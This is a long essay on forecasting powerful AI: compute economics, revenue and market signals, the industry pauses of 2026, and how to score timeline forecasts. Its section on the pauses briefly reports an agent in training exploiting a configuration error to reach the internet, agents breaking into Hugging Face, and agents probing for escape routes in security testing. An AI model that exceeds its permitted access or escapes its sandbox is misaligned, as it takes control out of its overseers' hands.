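The data center would produce 250 million tokens a second, enough for 7.5 million copies at ten times human speed or 750,000 at 100 times. If each chip managed only 50 tokens a second, there would be 750,000 copies at ten times human speed or 75,000 at 100 times. The estimates for 100 times human speed are optimistic, because a chip produces fewer tokens overall when it runs fewer copies at a higher speed.

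An agent that writes ten times as fast as a person does not necessarily work ten times as fast, because it rereads its files and earlier steps whenever it acts and may write pages of reasoning before a one-line command. OpenAI's October figures imply a cost of roughly $420 at customer prices for each eight-hour day of agent work, based on $2,400 a day per researcher for 5.7 such days.

A gigawatt costs $27 million to $41 million a day on Amodei's figures. If running the agents costs OpenAI a fifth of what it charges customers, that money would buy 330,000 to 490,000 eight-hour days of work. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do 30 million such days of work every day, so they would need 60 to 90 gigawatts.

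Both calculations are crude, and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Still, the price-based one is closer to what a customer would experience, and it suggests that the first powerful AI might run as tens of thousands of full-speed copies, short of the millions in Amodei's definition. Even so, 50,000 tireless Nobel-level researchers would be more than any country has.

### Why a believer might not buy more compute

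Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within three years. Patel said he would gladly pay $5 trillion to run one. He argued that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research.

Amodei answered that the problem was timing, because a company has to reserve data centers a year or two before it needs them. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If he assumed the same growth for two more years, he would order $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if the country of geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

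This caution is consistent with a 50% forecast. Suppose, for example, that each dollar of compute brings in $1.50 as long as customers want it, and that customers will spend $1.5 trillion if powerful AI arrives on time but only $300 billion if it is a year late.

| Compute bought | AI on time | AI a year late | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 billion profit | $100 billion profit | $100 billion profit |
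| $1 trillion | $500 billion profit | $700 billion loss | $100 billion loss |

The larger purchase does better on average only if the chance of the AI arriving on time is above two-thirds. Someone who thought the chance was 50% and someone who thought it was 5% would therefore both make the smaller purchase. So Anthropic's caution in February doesn't show that Amodei doubted his forecast, but it doesn't support the forecast either.

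The result depends on idle compute being worthless. If Anthropic could resell it at half price, the loss would shrink to $300 billion and the larger purchase would break even with the smaller one at exactly 50%. But resale would probably fail when Anthropic needed it, because a delay would leave every AI company with spare capacity at once. Patel also pointed out that a company that buys less may lose to a rival that buys more. Amodei agreed there was some gain from matching a rival but thought it was not worth the risk of bankruptcy.

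Anthropic's commitments for computing power and data centers have since reached some $900 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If they run for five years, the period Amodei used in his example, that is $180 billion a year, nearly five times Anthropic's sales over the past 12 months. The company must therefore be counting on several more years of fast growth.

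### What the revenue shows

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion in the first half of 2025. Patel said the company had told investors to expect profits from 2028. Amodei says AI companies make a profit when they have underestimated demand and bought too little compute. By that account, demand for Claude in 2026 exceeded Anthropic's plans.

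Amodei also found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, a prediction that is easier to check than the one about geniuses. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of 2026. If the $70 billion tripled three years in a row, OpenAI alone would reach $1.9 trillion by the end of 2029. That would require revenue to keep growing about as fast as compute. Such growth would show that customers value the models, though perhaps for ordinary programming rather than Nobel-level work.

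### What interest rates imply

Share prices reflect beliefs about particular companies as well as beliefs about AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates are a better guide to investors' expectations about AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. If long-term rates are low, investors presumably don't expect AI to transform the world soon.

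A simple version of the theory is r = ρ + g, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and g is the expected growth in spending per person. If ρ is 1%, the interest rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 16% when they are certain of 15% growth.

Suppose investors see an even chance that growth will rise after three years from 2% to 15%, the middle of Amodei's 10% to 20% range. Under this framework, if each doubling of spending is worth the same to people, as is usually assumed, the ten-year real interest rate should be about 3.5 percentage points higher than if nobody expected a change. But ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1% to 2.5% from 2023 to 2025, so most investors evidently didn't expect growth on that scale.

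This is better evidence against a sudden boom than against powerful AI. If growth took off only after eight years because companies and regulators adapt slowly, the ten-year rate would rise by 1.2 points, which other changes in the economy could easily hide.

Critics object that an investor who bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings. Chow and his co-authors reply that the investor could gain by borrowing now and spending early, but few people can borrow cheaply for 30 years. Critics also argue that AI might enrich the owners of companies while workers expect lower wages and save more, which would push interest rates down. Markets can also be slow to react to public news. American stocks reached a record high in February 2020, weeks after the new coronavirus made headlines.

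In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth sooner, yields should have risen.

Interest rates were rising in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Inflation, government debt and borrowing for data centers could all explain that. A rise of several percentage points in inflation-protected yields would be much stronger evidence for short timelines.

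### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, above the $83 offer price. They fell to $73.85 within a week, then climbed to a record $122.18 on December 3, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion (CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). The price rose 65% in six trading days, more than anything people learned in that time about the arrival of powerful AI could justify.

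Turning the price into a probability also requires guessing what the company would be worth without powerful AI. Suppose powerful AI would make Anthropic worth $5 trillion in four years, or $3.4 trillion today at a 10% yearly discount. If the company would be worth $300 billion without it, a price of $1.63 trillion implies a 43% chance of powerful AI. If it would be worth $1.5 trillion anyway, as a very successful software company, the same price implies only a 7% chance.

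Fear of catastrophe doesn't necessarily lower the share price either. The Business Times points out that investors gain if the warnings are exaggerated, and that nothing they own will matter if the warnings are right. The share price is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous human-level AI would be, as well as of when it will arrive.

### When the forecasters are also the investors

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a useful signal, because investors lose money when they are wrong. That is reasonable when the investor is an outsider who has studied the question independently. It is much less reasonable for Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments, which partly follow from Amodei's own expectations, so counting them in addition to his forecast would count the same opinion twice.

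The outside money is less independent than it looks. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. These companies make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so money they invest in an AI company can come back to them as orders. One research firm estimated that funds tracking stock indexes would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Those funds buy whatever is in the index, so their purchases don't reflect a view about AI.

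Nvidia and Google know things the public doesn't, such as how much compute customers are ordering, so their investments are some evidence of demand. But many investors were relying on the same few sources, including Anthropic's statements. Their money affects the forecast more directly by paying for data centers, which makes powerful AI more likely to arrive early whether or not the investors were right to expect it.

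### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

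In September an agent in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it used other agents to look for escape routes, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them some internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its frontier models without internet access.

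Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and the model's behavior. It will wait longer if those improvements are not good enough by January (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others.

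A delay at one company may not change when powerful AI arrives. A six-week pause at Anthropic delays powerful AI by six weeks only if every rival is at least six weeks behind Anthropic.

### Amodei's plan and the government's response

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His September essay had asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', democratic governments to help set the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. In Part 2, he wrote that a complete pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He still wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks, and he proposed a law that would let regulators block the training of unsafe models.

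The part of the proposal most relevant to the forecast would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

The effect would depend on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose companies build six generations by February 2029, and each makes research 25% faster than the one before. During each 90-day wait, researchers would keep using the older model and lose about 18 days of progress, or about three and a half months over six generations. If research stopped entirely during each wait, the total would be 18 months.

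The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, but he concedes that a trailing company can too, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

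Governments have mostly relied on voluntary measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Legislation has largely stalled in Congress, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, a few weeks before Amodei's window closes.

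### Reading a forecast that assumes no slowdown

Neither the February forecast nor Amodei's June forecast accounted for a deliberate slowdown. Both are best read as estimates of when powerful AI would arrive if companies kept building as fast as they could.

The chance that human-level AI will actually arrive by a given date also depends on the chance of a slowdown. Even odds over three years imply a 21% chance each year. At that rate, a slowdown that delayed progress by a full year would lower the chance of arrival by February 2029 from 50% to 37%, and a two-year delay would lower it to 21%.

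| Chance of a slowdown | If it costs one year | If it costs two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 41% |
| 60% | 42% | 33% |

Even a likely slowdown doesn't change the forecast much unless it lasts a long time. Given the political obstacles to a slowdown in the United States, a 30% chance of a one-year delay seems more realistic than a 60% chance of a two-year one.

Asking for a slowdown is also some evidence that Amodei believes his forecast, since a delay could shrink Anthropic's lead. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is right. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2029, he could say that the world took his advice and slowed down. To rule out that excuse, he would need to state now what would count as a slowdown, such as the leading American companies starting no larger training runs for six months, and how far it would move his dates. The delays so far add up to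 a few weeks at each company, so they could excuse missing the deadline by a month or two at most.

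## How to score a timeline forecast

You can score a forecast if it names an event, a date and a probability, and if people agree beforehand how to decide whether the event happened. There are no agreed rules for deciding whether Amodei's country of geniuses has arrived, and he left some doubt about the date. A single event would also reveal little about his skill as a forecaster, so most of the evidence comes from comparing forecasters' predictions on smaller questions and the probabilities they gave to powerful AI arriving in years that passed without it.

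### Four things to settle in advance

"AI will soon replace research engineers" is impossible to score. A scorable version needs four things:

- **An event.** AI does all the research engineering at one of the three largest AI companies.
- **A date.** It happens by December 31, 2028.
- **A probability.** The forecaster gives it 40%.
- **Resolution criteria.** These rules say who decides, what evidence they use, and what happens if the evidence never appears.

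Forecasters often neglect to specify how to score a question that can't be resolved. Suppose someone had asked in early 2026 whether METR would measure a time horizon of 100 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable, so the question might have had no answer. The criteria should specify whether scorers drop such a question or count it as a miss.

Redwood Research's tests for powerful AI could provide a specific event for scoring Amodei's forecast. He might assign a 50% probability to the statement "By February 28, 2029, an AI system can do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields." He and his critics could each choose two judges, those four could choose a fifth, and the panel would have to reach a verdict even though its members would still argue.

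### What readers hear in "could" and "expect"

In 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed far less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

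In the 1960s, a CIA survey asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what probabilities they attached to many such words. Wark reports the results in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The analysts most often read "could" as 50% and "expect" as 80%. But only 60% of them answered within ten points of the most common answer for "could", and 64% for "expect". Wark required 70% to call the answers a consensus.

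Anthropic went from saying in its March 2025 submission that powerful AI "could" arrive by early 2027 to saying "we expect" it on its website. A typical analyst in Wark's survey would have read the first as a 50% chance and the second as an 80% chance. Redwood Research read both as weaker. Kent would not have given "could" a number, because he listed it as a synonym for "possible", which he reserved for events whose odds an analyst couldn't estimate.

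Speakers and listeners also use these words differently. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes a study in which people saw a range of projections for sea-level rise and completed a sentence about what was "possible". They chose a rise with a 10% chance, but later judged its chance to be about 50%. But when Juanchich and her colleagues let people choose their own words, most people described the most likely outcome, though they still overestimated its probability.

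"Powerful AI could come as early as 2026" gives the early end of a range, like the sea-level sentence. Amodei may have thought there was a small chance of powerful AI in 2026, while many readers took the sentence to mean even odds.

"On track" is harder still to convert into a number. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives this label to three of its six open forecasts, including one that AI will pass every human test by 2029. Unless progress is compared with an expected path, such as the one Greenblatt drew up for March 2027, "on track" only means that AI is improving.

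Readers' interpretations of a probability word are much closer to its intended meaning when the text includes a numerical range. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports. When a sentence included a range in brackets, such as "very unlikely (5–20%)", readers' own ranges overlapped with the official one by 66% on average, compared with 32% for the words alone. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers, and a vague word also protects the speaker from blame.

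A forecast that gives only a year can also mislead, because the year could be the forecaster's most likely year or his median, the date by which he gives even odds. A commenter on the AI Futures blog thought the group expected AGI before a superhuman coder, because a table listed 2029 for AGI and 2030 for the coder. But 2029 was one forecaster's most likely year, and 2030 was his median. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. If powerful AI has a 21% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the most likely year is always the next one, but the total chance takes three years to reach 50%.

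### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. On average, she expects to score

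q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, so she does best by making the first term zero, which means stating what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The distance between p and y is not a proper score. Someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

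The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(p), where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when a very confident forecaster is wrong. Failed forecasts of 99% and 99.9% have Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 6.9. A failed 100% forecast has an infinite logarithmic score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

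The outcome of Amodei's most famous forecast can't affect his Brier score, because a 50% chance that the country of geniuses arrives on time earns 0.25 either way. His 90% forecast for February 2036 would earn 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, Anthropic's "we expect" would score 0.25 if it meant 50% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

### Three forecasters, five questions

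In this invented example, three forecasters answer five questions in December 2026, and all five questions resolve by the end of 2027.

| By the end of 2027 | Ana | Ben | Carla | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of METR's month-long tasks | 95% | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents complete half of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 95% | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| An AI manager runs a shop for six months without a rescue | 97% | 40% | 20% | No |
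| At least 30% of US businesses use AI | 20% | 40% | 30% | No |
| Patel replaces his video editors with AI | 10% | 40% | 10% | No |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 | |
| **Average logarithmic score** | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.31 | |

Carla wins on both scores. Ana beats Ben on the Brier score but loses to him on the logarithmic score because of the shop. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the organizers of a contest have to choose the score before it starts.

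Ben's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since he gave every event a 40% chance and two of the five happened. But they don't help anyone work out which two, because they have no resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. One simple measure of resolution is a forecaster's average probability for the events that happened minus the average for those that didn't. This gap is zero for Ben, 45 points for Carla (65% against 20%) and 53 points for Ana (95% against 42%). Ana separates the events best but is badly calibrated, since she gave them an average probability of 63% and only 40% happened.

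Carla was also lucky. If her probabilities had been exactly right, she would have averaged about 0.18 over many sets of questions like these. Calibration takes even longer to judge. Of 20 independent events that a forecaster puts at 70%, about 14 should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be normal. The forecaster could easily get the same record if the events really had an 80% chance of happening.

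### How the criteria change the verdict

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will write 90% of code by a certain date. On that date, AI writes 90% of the code at one AI company and much less elsewhere. The same forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if one company is enough, but 0.64, sixteen times as bad, if the whole industry has to reach 90%.

"Written" also needs a definition. Suppose agents generate 90% of all lines, and developers keep every line of their own but only 44% of the agents' lines (the share kept in the sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite). AI would then account for only 80% of the final code, so a forecast of 90% would be a hit if scored on generated lines and a miss if scored on saved lines. AI Forecast Ledger lists Amodei's prediction of this kind as missed.

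AI Forecast Ledger's verdict on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows how a scorer can replace one claim with another. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. The site judges this by employment and marks it missed because the number of radiologists in the United States grew 17% between 2014 and 2023. Employment is a reasonable test of his advice to stop training radiologists but a poor test of whether AI reads scans better, because hospitals might have many other reasons to keep hiring. Scorers could fairly reach different verdicts on the two claims.

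### Scoring a forecast before the event happens

When a forecast date passes without the event, we can calculate how much trust should shift from one forecaster to another. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date and forecaster B gives it 5%. If the event doesn't happen by then, A gave that outcome 50% and B gave it 95%, so we multiply the odds in A's favor by 0.50/0.95, which roughly halves them.

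That is weak evidence, because A thought a miss was as likely as not. But if both then give the same odds for the next period, and the one after that, the misses add up. The table starts with someone who trusts them equally:

| Misses in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 50% | 34% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |

If the event happens, the odds move by a factor of ten in A's favor (0.50/0.05), so one success would outweigh three misses but not four. The logarithmic score gives the same result by addition. On each miss, A's score is 0.64 worse than B's, which is the natural logarithm of 1.9, the factor by which the odds move toward B.

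The multiplication works only if each forecast covers a new period and assumes that the event did not happen in the earlier ones. If A had said 50% by 2027 and 60% by 2028, the probability A gave to 2028 after a miss in 2027 would be 20%. Using 60% for the second miss would count the first year twice.

Outcomes will distinguish real forecasts only slowly. Amodei's even odds imply about a 21% chance of human-level AI by February 2027, while Ord's 10% within three years implies about 3.5% in the first year. If it hasn't arrived by February 2027, the odds favoring Amodei's forecast over Ord's should be multiplied by only 0.82. If it still hasn't arrived by February 2029, the total factor would be about 0.56. How much someone should then change their own probability also depends on how much they trusted each forecast beforehand.

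### Scoring a whole range of dates

A timeline gives a probability for every date, so scoring it at one date wastes information. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of them. Imagine asking "Has it arrived yet?" every day, and giving the forecaster a Brier score for each day. The CRPS adds them up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecaster's probability of arrival by date t. H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. A forecaster who names one date with complete certainty gets a score equal to the number of years she is off by. Spreading the probability over several years reduces the penalty for a miss but adds a small penalty even when the guess is good.

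The table compares a fast forecaster, who gives 50% for each three-year period, with a slow one, who gives 10%. Each entry is the sum of one forecaster's Brier scores on ten yearly dates, from February 2027 to February 2036, which is a rough version of the CRPS.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Mid-2030 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Mid-2032 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
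| Mid-2033 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Not by February 2036 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The fast forecaster wins if powerful AI arrives before about 2033, even if that is three years after her even-odds date. This seems right, since a forecast of 2029 would have helped people prepare for an arrival in 2032 more than a forecast of the 2040s would.

If a forecaster gives some chance, say 5%, that the event will never happen, and it does happen, every later date adds a small penalty and the full score grows without limit. Scorers can avoid this by agreeing on a final date, as the table does. They don't have to wait until then to start scoring, because one more yearly score comes due each February.

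### Small, overlapping and hand-picked records

Many questions about AI depend on the same trend. If one model improves at programming, mathematics and computer use, 20 questions about benchmarks in those areas may all resolve the same way. With n questions and an average correlation of r between the forecaster's errors, the effective number of independent questions is about n / (1 + (n − 1)r). For 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9, so a forecaster who got nearly all of them right may have been right about only one trend.

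The choice of claims can distort a record even more. AI Forecast Ledger says it logs the "loudest" public predictions, and one of the five it has settled came true. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 80 unsurprising predictions at 90% and 20 startling ones at 20%. About 72 of the first group and four of the second will come true. A website that quoted only the startling ones, without their probabilities, would show about four hits in 20, the same rate as the ledger's. Forecasters who mention only their successes create the opposite error. To avoid both errors, scorers need a complete list of predictions compiled before the results were known.

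Scoring predictions before their deadlines can also make people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true in 2027 but can't fail until 2029. If you score a set of such predictions in 2027 and count only the settled ones, all of those will be correct.

A forecast like "one to three years" is also hard to score because people can repeat it forever. Scorers should keep the original deadline for each statement. If Amodei repeats the forecast in February 2027, they should add one due in February 2030, leave the first one due in February 2029, and ask him how likely he now thinks the earlier date is. If the yearly chance is constant, his 50% for February 2029 should have dropped to 37%. If he still says 50%, he must think the yearly chance has risen from 21% to 29%, and scorers can ask him why.

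Vague time periods need similar treatment. Amodei's forecast of a "very strong chance" in "the next few years" dates from January 2026. The largest groups of Wark's respondents took "the next few years" to mean three, four or five years, so the deadline could be anywhere from January 2029 to January 2031.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, became a target for the whole industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it more or less self-fulfilling. A chief executive who predicts powerful AI and raises billions of dollars to build it can affect the outcome, unlike a weather forecaster. If he is right, he should score well, but some of the credit belongs to his influence.

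### Tetlock's experts and the one-time event

In the best-known research on how well experts forecast, published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probabilities from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than these experts. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range questions in their own field. The experts whom journalists consulted most also tended to be less accurate.

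Tetlock's results are a reason to give Amodei's confidence less weight, because he is famous and his forecast rests largely on one big idea about computing power. But simply extending trends beat Tetlock's experts, and extending METR's trend puts AI at month-long tasks between 2027 and 2030. The results are therefore a better argument against relying on Amodei's authority than against short timelines.

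Tetlock later found that some people consistently forecast well. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, his team identified the top 2% of its volunteers as "superforecasters". The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. They updated their forecasts often and in small steps, and they got regular feedback because most questions were resolved within about a year.

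Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI would be a one-time event, so nobody has a record of predicting it. They add that someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on a vaguer event decades away. AI researchers know the technology but may have no skill at forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but may not know the technology, and there is no evidence on how much weight each group should get. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

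An event can be forecastable even if it happens only once. Tetlock's tournament scored people by pooling many questions about such events, like a particular president leaving office. AGI forecasts are hard to score because few comparable long-range questions have known answers.

In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. So short-range skill may carry over to some long-range questions. It is unknown whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders, and a good record on one-year AI questions should count for more in judging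 a forecast for 2028 than a forecast for 2040.

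## What company leaders predicted and what happened

The heads of the big AI companies have predicted AI's abilities fairly well, although they usually expected them some months too soon. They have been much worse at predicting how AI would change companies and jobs. They also profit when people believe in short timelines, and they see new models months before the public does.

### Eleven forecasts

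The table gives two verdicts on each forecast. The strict verdict is based on what most listeners would take the words to mean, with the stated date as the deadline and hedges such as "may" ignored. The loose verdict is based on the most favorable reasonable reading.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | An hour's talk with AI is "basically like a generally well educated human" in two or three years | Untested | Hit |
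| Musk, December 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Missed | First half hit |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others probably have AI in 2025 that can be "a sort of midlevel engineer" | Missed | Hit for short, clear tasks |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs are in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | Missed | Hit by other companies |
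| Amodei, March 2025 | AI is writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Missed | Hit on some Anthropic teams |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months | Missed | Hit for some engineers |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Claude may reach Anthropic's third safety level in 2025 | Unconfirmed | Hit |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | Hit | Hit |
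| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated research intern by September 2026 | Missed | Hit |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months | Open | Open |

Only one of these forecasts has clearly come true if they are read strictly, and only Musk's has failed outright if they are read loosely. These are famous claims, and claims usually become famous because they are startling, so the leaders' full record is probably better than this list suggests.

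Hassabis's prediction that AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025 was about Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs. Other companies already had such drugs in trials when he made it. Isomorphic had nothing in trials by that date, and in January 2026 he moved the deadline to the end of 2026.

Zuckerberg's claim fails the strict test because the agents of 2025 weren't dependable enough, as the maintainers who reviewed their code for METR found.

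Anthropic's third safety level covers AI that could, for example, help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the company applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without confirming that the model had reached that level.

### "90 percent of the code"

The best-known forecast in the table comes from a public interview in March 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, which has a transcript on its event page. When Mike Froman, the council's president, asked about jobs, Amodei gave the example of programming, where he said AI was making the most progress. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it.

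He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people had to do those things, he said, AI would make them more productive, but it would eventually take over "all those little islands" too.

Amodei didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic, and across the industry it clearly failed. He expected it to come true between June and September 2025. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Microsoft put its share of AI-written code at roughly 30% in mid-2025, and Google had reported about 25% in late 2024. Companies count such code differently, but that can hardly explain a 60-point gap between Microsoft's figure and the forecast.

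Anthropic itself came closer. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated from public statements and private conversations with employees that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic's staff merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would be nearer 90% if it included single-use scripts, but Redwood doubted that most people would count those.

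Amodei defended the forecast three times:

- In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code.
- In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, and Amodei answered that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".
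- In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers. He added that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

The first two defenses describe something narrower than the forecast, and the third is hard to reconcile with a figure Anthropic published later. In June 2026 the company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code in May. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had reached 90%. Fourteen months after the interview, it may still have been short of the 90% that Amodei had expected within six months. In October 2025 Redwood had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months, which was about right or slightly too soon.

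Redwood interpreted Amodei as giving the forecast a 65% chance of coming true within six months. It estimated that someone who had trusted Amodei and Redwood equally should afterward trust Redwood slightly more than twice as much as Amodei. Redwood was more concerned that Amodei hadn't plainly admitted the miss, and it worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit being wrong if powerful AI did not arrive by early 2027.

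The blogger John Gruber was kinder. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decided that Amodei was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile", though he had saved the quotation for a year expecting to laugh at it.

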